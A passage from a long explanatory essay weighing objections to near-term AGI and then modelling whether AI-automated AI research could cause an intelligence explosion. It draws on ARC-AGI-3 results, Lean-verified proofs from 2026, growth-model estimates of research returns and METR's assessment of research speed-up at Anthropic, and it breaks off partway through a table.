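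Other critics focus on learning. Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training, which is the limitation behind Bostrom's remark about the new recruit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a more practical version of this criticism in June 2025. He imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next student, who has never played either. Patel thinks that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their own failures, and that a user can't give a model this ability by rewriting its instructions.

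Models also need far more examples than people do. They train on trillions of words, whereas a person hears or reads perhaps a few hundred million by adulthood. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a system could have a great many skills but little intelligence.

The remaining objection is the one raised by METR's and Epoch's data, that progress may be confined to work a computer can mark.

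### What the AAAI survey asked

Critics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. AAAI published the results in March with a report by 24 experienced researchers.

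Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots, so the 76% may be a share of well under 475 people, perhaps those with the strongest views. Some respondents agreed with Marcus. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons as well as a person.

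The survey also doesn't settle the date, because someone who doubts that scaling is enough can still expect the missing idea within ten years. The computer scientist Cal Newport complains that people who warn about superintelligence never explain how anyone would build it. In a comment under Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a safety researcher who shares his doubts about language models replies that human brains run on some algorithm, and that researchers will look for another approach if this one fails. He thinks a 50% chance of superintelligence within 20 years is a more reasonable estimate than confidence either way. The AAAI report's chapter on robots similarly finds no intrinsic obstacle to machines that match people in the physical world, though it argues that reading and watching teach a system which things occur together, while acting lets it test what causes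 what.

### ARC-AGI, from grids to games

Chollet designed a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, to measure that efficiency. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, and memorised facts hardly help. Language models scored close to zero for years while developers made them thousands of times larger. In December 2024, OpenAI's early reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing power.

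A harder second version followed in March 2025, and reasoning models at first again scored in single digits. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, the main advance was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, then repeatedly gets feedback and improves it. Some competitive entries used networks with only 7 million weights that had never been trained on text. The critics were therefore right that making language models bigger would not solve these puzzles by itself, but researchers found what was missing within a few years.

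ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. A player must explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Human testers have solved every game, though OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

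These scores looked odd for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the trouble to the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and some short notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

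ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes these results, where "effort" is how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter (keeps reasoning, summarises) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

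The model and the games are the same in both columns, so the gap comes from memory. The amount of reasoning hardly matters when the model has a good memory, but without one it misses more than a third of the score even at maximum effort. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, so the better memory is not just a trick for winning at games. ARC Prize still thinks a true AGI should manage with the standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies.

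The fair way to measure progress over time is to compare scores on the standard harness, which rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this too. Even the smaller rise is very large for a single generation of models.

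Astra also learned quickly. With the better memory and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after AI could solve the games. So the objection that AI needs much more experience than people is out of date for small, unfamiliar games. AI still needs vastly more data for its initial training, but a company can do that training once and then copy the result.

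LeCun's objection also looks weaker than it did. Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should follow, in a shorthand it invented as it played. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. Such notes and programs are world models in the ordinary sense, though of very small worlds. They are also partly symbolic, as Marcus would have recommended, but the network wrote the symbolic part itself.

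The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them happens by chance, so ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. LeCun's objection has not been refuted for the physical world, where a cup may slip and no set of rules covers every case. A robot controlled by the same kind of model as today's would refute it by learning the work in an unfamiliar kitchen or workshop about as fast as a person does.

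### The mathematics of 2026

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. Exactly six months later, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

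Most of the larger claims in between rely on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but people must still confirm that the statement it proves matches the problem they care about. The table is current as of late November 2026.

| Claim | Announced | What supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | A Lean proof | The written paper gives a different argument |
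| 722 manuscripts on many problems (OpenAI) | 6 October | Lean proofs for many of them | OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | 26 October | A Lean proof; five outside physicists are satisfied | The written proof is unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | A Lean proof that outside experts have certified | Nobody has read the whole argument |
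| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 20 November | A 79-page paper | A data file needed for a key step |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can stop being smooth. About 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). In the proof, an outside force pushes the fluid, which the official rules permit. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven such problems, said the question had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

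There was also a dispute about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and he asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts the two kept in its coding tool. OpenAI denied it and said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence.

OpenAI's model proved only the first half of the official problem on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten knows of no similar groundwork for the second half and guesses that a solution is far off. If an AI proved that half, it would be good evidence that AI can work without an existing human research programme to complete.

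The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. A day after he released it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several separately written programs had checked the logic. Any error would have to have been missed by all of these checks. Clay still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This is because its rules require two years in print and general acceptance, not because of a known fault in the proof.

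Alpöge says in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times) that he chose the approach to the Riemann proof and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. The proof is therefore the joint work of an expert and a model, and nobody can say how original Claude's part was until people understand the proof. Still, it is hard to argue that such models only recombine what they have seen, at least in mathematics.

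LeCun's arithmetic is the weakest of these arguments. A proof of 17 million lines would be impossible if every mistake were permanent. But a mistake does little harm if something catches it, and Lean catches every logical mistake in a proof.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

A checker catches mistakes, and it also makes a model useful on problems it rarely solves. If a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%, and the proof checker Lean can identify a correct proof. If the model had the same success rate with business plans or research topics, its user would have 500 proposals and no quick way to find the five or so good ones. A company can get more attempts by buying more computing power, but that helps only where the results can be checked quickly.

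Mathematics is among the easiest kinds of work to check, so the 2026 results are weak evidence against the objection about uncheckable work. Some details even support it. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed in October that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably sound, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Lean does not check whether the two versions match. Alpöge likewise warned that his summary of Claude's part of the Riemann argument "might make zero sense".

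Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI suggests that he may be right, but also that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. Models could then prove great theorems but still struggle with tasks like planning a wedding. METR found poor judgement in its November tests, which fits the second possibility. A good test would have AI systems and experienced scientists each choose research projects, with judges who don't know who chose which. The objection would be refuted if, two years later, the AI's projects had succeeded as often as the scientists' across several fields.

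Marcus's objection about reliability stands for a similar reason. Repeated attempts can make up for unreliability in mathematics, but an agent that deletes the wrong files cannot try again. In October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. To refute Marcus, agents would have to finish roughly 99% of day-long jobs in a real workplace, including kinds of work they had not trained on, and report their own failures. His broader claim about unfamiliar cases is harder to test, because outsiders rarely know what a model trained on. New games with secret rules come closest to testing it, and the results have gone against him.

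Models also still do not learn on the job. Astra's better memory in ARC-AGI-3 helped it through one game, but its weights stayed the same, and its summaries resemble the notes in Patel's saxophone lesson. The summaries worked far better than Patel's story would suggest, though a game is much shorter than a career. A model could overcome the objection by working in one job for six months without retraining, if its mistakes fell as quickly as a new employee's and its experience helped it handle new duties. Patel expects such a breakthrough to have abrupt effects, because copies of a model working in thousands of different jobs could pool what they learn.

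### More than one kind of intelligence

Some critics think the question is confused. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, but that doesn't make it smarter than a human. Kelly also thought every design involves trade-offs, so no mind could be best at everything. Riemer and Peter raise a similar objection.

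These critics are right that no single number captures intelligence. An index such as Epoch's is a useful average, but two models with the same score can have quite different strengths. Machines can still be compared with people one ability at a time. If a machine does better than the best human teams at AI research, hacking, persuasion and military planning, that is enough to support a warning about loss of control, however overall intelligence is measured.

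For the same reason, Kelly's point about trade-offs is weaker than it looks. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, but a company can run a model on a whole data centre, or train separate models for separate tasks and have them work together.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Human brains have changed little in many thousands of years, but tools, knowledge and institutions have greatly increased human power. A more intelligent machine would therefore not automatically be more powerful, and people who use AI become more powerful too. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Contests between AI and expert teams can settle both predictions without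 an agreed definition of intelligence.

Uneven ability does matter when a job needs several skills. A system that is superhuman at nine parts of a job and hopeless at the tenth can't do the job alone, and its average score won't reflect this. Getting better at the nine will change little, but once the system is adequate at the tenth, it may suddenly be able to do the whole job. A steady rise in benchmark scores is therefore a poor guide to when AI could replace a scientist or run a company.

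## Can AI that improves AI produce an intelligence explosion?

AI research requires several skills, so AI might go quite suddenly from helping with it to doing all of it. Irving John Good's argument that this would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion rests on four premises.

1. People can build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI.
2. That machine can design a successor that is better at it still.
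3. Each successor can do the same, many times over.
4. The improvements don't become so small, or so slow to arrive, that progress dies away.

Good took the fourth premise for granted, but it can fail even when the others hold. If the first successor is 10% better, the next 5% better, the one after that 2.5% better and so on, each machine designs a better one, yet the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an explosion, recognized that Good's argument needed more support. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) proposed that each side state what return it expects from using intelligence to make more intelligence, so that historical evidence could refute those expectations.

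### The argument as a growth model

Economists now do roughly what Yudkowsky asked. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of invention that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to reach the same level of ability. Let R be research effort. Then:

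growth rate of A = *c* × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant *c* sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by less than that, because researchers working side by side partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once A has quadrupled.

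While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire staff and buy chips. If AI does all of it, doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or *r*, is the number of doublings of efficiency that each doubling of research effort eventually produces. When *r* is above 1, a doubling of effort produces more than one doubling of efficiency, which in turn produces more than one doubling of effort. The table shows the result when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes time T.

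| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 0.35T | 6.3T |
| 1 | The same | T | 10T |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 14.5T | 53T |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If T is three months, ten doublings take about 19 months in the first row, two and a half years in the second and 13 years in the third. A lower λ makes these times less different. At λ = 0.5, the first row takes about 23 months and the last just over five years. So *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how sharply.

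Progress could still be very fast with *r* below 1, because automation would sharply increase research effort at the start. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If software efficiency had been tripling every year, it would have doubled about every seven and a half months. A tenfold jump in research effort with λ = 0.5 would cut that to about two and a half months. Even at *r* = 0.7, the next five doublings would take about 16 months, compared with more than three years at the old pace. People living through this might well call it an explosion, although the growth rate would be falling throughout.

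### Why the runaway case has to end

At *r* = 1.2 the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 9.2T. No real computer can reach that point, because any calculation needs some minimum number of operations. Cunningham and colleagues point out, for example, that a routine already using half of its chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. As more of the software approaches limits like this, ideas get harder to find, β rises and *r* eventually drops below 1.

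Developers also need time to train and test each new model. Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time each round of improvement takes falls rapidly towards zero. If each round takes at least a month, efficiency might grow by a larger factor every month and outpace any exponential, but it will still be finite on every date. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes this delay as a factor, alongside the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of improvement.

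These limits rule out infinite intelligence, which hardly anyone predicts, but they don't rule out ten more doublings, and nobody knows how much room for improvement is left. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms alone cut the training needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 in seven years, which is more than nine doublings in efficiency.

### Estimates of *r*

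If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, the extra research effort must have offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Then *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from historical data, before any AI does research by itself.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did this for several kinds of software in a 2024 survey of methods. They estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some other fields, such as image recognition. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this evidence as imperfect and mixed. Eth and Davidson put the returns high enough that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every row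 of the table above.

Cunningham and colleagues get an *r* of about 1. They take both software efficiency and research effort (staff and computing power combined) to have tripled each year. Other published estimates of efficiency growth lead to quite different values of *r*. The table below applies the same division to the estimates they list, keeping their figure for effort.

| Growth in efficiency each year | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
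|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Initial training, the estimate they use | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 2.1 |

Effort is uncertain too, because companies don't publish how they divide research spending between salaries, experiments and running AI agents. If effort has grown faster than threefold a year, every figure in the last column is too high. The data therefore can't show whether the true value is above or below 1, and small differences around 1 matter a great deal over ten doublings.

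Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think ideas are probably getting harder to find, based on their own model of the feedback loop. According to Noahpinion, they also find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last. Their result makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, as it is in every row of the first table. This prevents an explosion only if the difficulty grows faster than the extra AI researchers can make up for.

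### How strong the loop is now

All these estimates of *r* describe a future in which AI does the whole of AI research. Until then, better software adds less to research effort than the simple model assumes. Cunningham and colleagues have a version for the present, which multiplies three quantities:

- the returns to research, which they put at about 1
- the gain in ability from more efficient software, which is about 4.5 points on Epoch's index, the ECI, for each doubling
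- the gain in research effort from each ECI point

Progress sustains itself if the product is above 1. With the first two values fixed, that happens when a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

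They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey about a model from the same period as Opus 4.8, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much further from the threshold, and calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would need to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". The 9% figure implies that it would need to be less than twice as strong. Much of the difference could come from different assumptions about how useful today's AI is. The formula above would give a gap of 5 to 10 times if AI had made researchers only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, which is no less believable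 than four times. Better measurements inside companies would narrow this disagreement.

Both calculations have a weakness as forecasts because they describe an average over a period when AI could do only parts of the job. The return on each point appears to be rising. As Cunningham and colleagues note, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The last few points before AI can work without people may matter most, since they remove the need to wait for a human. Naam answers, correctly, that diminishing returns remain even when AI works alone. But the strength of the loop would then depend on *r*, and the estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

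Adding more AI researchers may also help less than the model assumes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes making AI cheaper to run from making it able to do new things. Cheaper AI allows more copies of the same researcher to run. If some tasks still need a person, the copies will soon be waiting for that person, and only a more capable AI can remove the delay.

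Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments with groups of agents and finds that adding agents solves many problems faster but does little to help the group solve harder ones. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts more repetition and waste as companies add agents. In the growth model, both are reasons to expect a low λ. OpenAI's 10,000 agents did solve a very hard problem about fluids, but without a run using 100 agents, we can't tell how much the other 9,900 contributed.

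### When computing power runs short

The growth model treats research effort as a single quantity, but a company produces it from researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a "software-only" explosion, the number of AI researchers multiplies while the number of chips stays the same. Whether that can work depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company trying to keep costs down will use σ% more computing power per researcher. A value above 1 means the two replace each other fairly easily, while a value below 1 means each is of little use without the other.

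The value of σ has a large effect on an explosion. Under a standard formula that gives researchers and computing power equal weight, a company with a hundred times as many researchers but no more computing power would increase its research effort about 30-fold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, and only about twofold if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers couldn't more than double it.

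Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is above 1, a software-only explosion requires *r* above 1, the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to be higher, above 2 in the equal-weight example. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that implausible, partly because if it were true, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI.

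They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their resources from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this pattern gives a σ of 2.58, so an explosion would be possible.

But the models also grew, so testing an idea at close to full scale takes far more computing power than it did in 2014. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

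These opposite answers come from the same 27 observations, and some of the data are guesses. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI used a third as much computing for research as for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

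AI researchers might ease the compute bottleneck by choosing experiments better or by learning more from small ones. If they could learn twice as much from every experiment, the ceiling on research effort would double. But that would be a one-time gain, and they would have to keep finding ways to learn more from the same chips to sustain an explosion. How much more they could learn is perhaps the most important unknown in the argument about compute, and we can't determine it from historical data on human researchers.

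A company could test it directly. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill make the general case for such experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest some designs. The best and most expensive is to randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and computing power. The cheapest is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If doubling the researchers alone barely helped, σ would be low.

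A shortage of computing power also wouldn't stop progress, because the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. AI may speed that up by designing better chips and, later, by helping to build and run the factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats these as separate feedback loops and concludes that a loop that includes chip production is very likely to accelerate eventually. It would be slower to start, since factories take years to build, so it is a much poorer fit for scenarios in which an explosion happens within months.

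### The philosophers' objections

David Chalmers's 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" is the best-known philosophical defence of Good's argument. Chalmers argues that human-level AI will lead to AI that surpasses people, and then to AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. His argument depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

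He defends the thesis by arguing that small differences in intelligence between people can lead to large differences in what they invent. Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, yet he helped invent the computer. A machine 10% better at design might therefore produce a successor much more than 10% better.

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replies that a claim this extraordinary needs much stronger support. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical resources are limited. He also argues that huge increases in computing power have usually produced only modest gains in performance. In chess, for example, a program's rating has risen by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of its computing power.

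The Turing example looks weak in this light. It shows how much a gifted person could do when computing was new and its great ideas were still undiscovered. The industry now employs many thousands of gifted people to produce smaller advances. Thorstad illustrates this with the semiconductor industry, which by the 2010s needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace.

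Yet the same history gives an *r* of roughly 5, well above 1, because research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. If transistors could have designed chips, with research effort rising in proportion to their number, chip progress would have exploded even though ideas were getting so much harder to find. Transistors can't design chips, and Thorstad's point about modest gains in performance concerns this missing step, since more computation has to become more research for the feedback loop to work.

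A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) takes up the same point with a simple mathematical model. If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. The post argues that machine design may well resemble chess in this respect, which would refute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

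Both arguments run into the problem that intelligence has no natural scale. Each equal gain in chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so steady progress looks linear in rating but exponential in odds. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem because their condition holds or fails regardless of the scale used for ability. On the ECI, too, each doubling of computing power adds only a fixed number of points, as Thorstad would predict, but the loop can still sustain itself if each point adds 15% to research effort. Thorstad's observation is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the loop will sustain itself until someone measures that percentage.

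In his 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", François Chollet, who later designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued that the case for an explosion rests on a mistaken idea of intelligence, because no mind is intelligent in general. He wrote that human minds suit human bodies and surroundings, and that most of what people can do comes from books, tools and institutions that no single brain could have invented. He also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely change the world. In his view, civilisation already improves itself, since science provides better tools for doing science, yet scientific progress looks roughly steady although the number of scientists has grown enormously.

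Yudkowsky answered him the same year. He argued that some abilities carry over to very unfamiliar surroundings, since people have walked on the Moon with brains that did not evolve for it. He also argued that civilisation has never improved the intelligence behind its own progress, because scientists could improve their instruments but not their brains. An AI that redesigns AI would be changing that intelligence, which has so far stayed fixed.

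This second reply identifies a real difference, but it doesn't show that changing the fixed part would be enough. Chollet's better argument is about an AI researcher's surroundings, which consist of data, chips and the results of experiments. A smarter researcher with no more of these might soon run out of things to learn, which is the compute bottleneck again. His claim that high intelligence seldom leads to great achievements is weaker, because a company could run a million copies of its best researcher and give them all the same goal.

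### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve as abruptly at AI research as it did at mathematics. In passages quoted by Noahpinion, he argues that AI quickly surpasses the best humans wherever a computer can check the answer and the model can practise thousands of times, and that AI research has "those same verifiable properties". He thinks this research mostly rewards persistence and a talent for combining ideas from neighbouring fields, which are strengths of current models. He expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would think about ten times as fast and work around the clock.

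The comparison holds for much of the work. A programmer who rewrites a routine to run faster can measure the result within minutes, and anyone can check whether a small model reaches a given score with less training. METR's experiment on speeding up training found that AI agents can make small but real gains on this kind of problem.

Other parts of AI research are slow and expensive to check. The proof checker Lean can confirm a proof on an ordinary computer, and a valid proof stays valid. But a new neural network design may help a small model and do nothing for a large one, so a company may have to spend weeks on a costly training run to find out whether it works at full size. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software progress has depended on scale, with faster gains on large models than on small ones.

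That limits what Patel's 50-fold gain can achieve. Suppose a company can run 1,000 serious experiments a month, and one promising idea in a hundred works. It will find about ten improvements a month, whether its researchers suggest a thousand ideas or a million. Faster thinkers would help only by choosing better ideas to test. That takes judgement, and there are far fewer examples with verified answers to practise it on.

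AI research also has no agreed definition of success. A mathematician can give a model a precisely stated conjecture to prove, but "more intelligent" has no such precise definition. Researchers use benchmarks instead, and a system trained hard for a benchmark may improve at little else. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to easily checked skills is more likely in the near term than a general one. It could make AI far better at mathematics, programming and running its own software, while progress on messier work remained slow.

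Easy gains also run out. Patel himself describes the mathematical successes as picking "low-hanging fruit". If two parts of a training process cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, the whole process still costs half as much, and further progress depends on the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. The spurt could become something larger if it led to a discovery that also helped with the other part, such as a way for models to learn from a few examples while they work.

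## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The strength of the feedback loop today depends on how much AI already helps the people who build it. Cunningham and colleagues had to take that figure from a survey of Anthropic's engineers, though they didn't trust the survey. Better evidence appeared in November 2026, after Anthropic let outsiders study its internal data.

Speeding up AI research with AI can mean different things. A model can help a human researcher, for example by writing the code for an experiment that the researcher designs and interprets. It can automate a single task, such as making a training routine run faster, while the researcher does something else. In a closed loop, AI systems would choose the research questions, run the experiments, judge the results and train their own successors, and people would no longer limit the pace. Good's argument is about a closed loop, but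 models that only help researchers could still make a laboratory much faster, which would already be recursive self-improvement in its weak form.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, had access to Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

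The access was unusually broad. Zvi quotes METR's list of what its staff could see, which includes:

- benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released
- records of how efficient its algorithms had become, both in initial training and in reinforcement learning
- the computing power that went into training in many different areas
- staff numbers, and which people had produced which advances
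- staff surveys, the amount of code written, and spending on AI agents
- about 15 interviews with key staff

Anthropic held back a few items that it considered too sensitive.

METR's main public figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capabilities index. METR found that Anthropic's progress on this index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

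This result depends a good deal on unreleased models. Three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

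Most of the METR staff on the project concluded, from the confidential evidence as well as the index, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR had some reason to expect a smaller speed-up, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a large speed-up needs a large increase in some other input.

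METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious explanation, did not cause the present speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Progress is 1.9 times as fast, an increase of 0.9. AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The table applies the same 80% to METR's other figures.

| Overall speed-up | What the figure is | Speed-up from AI alone |
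|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's judgement | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | Low end of the AECI interval | 1.4 |
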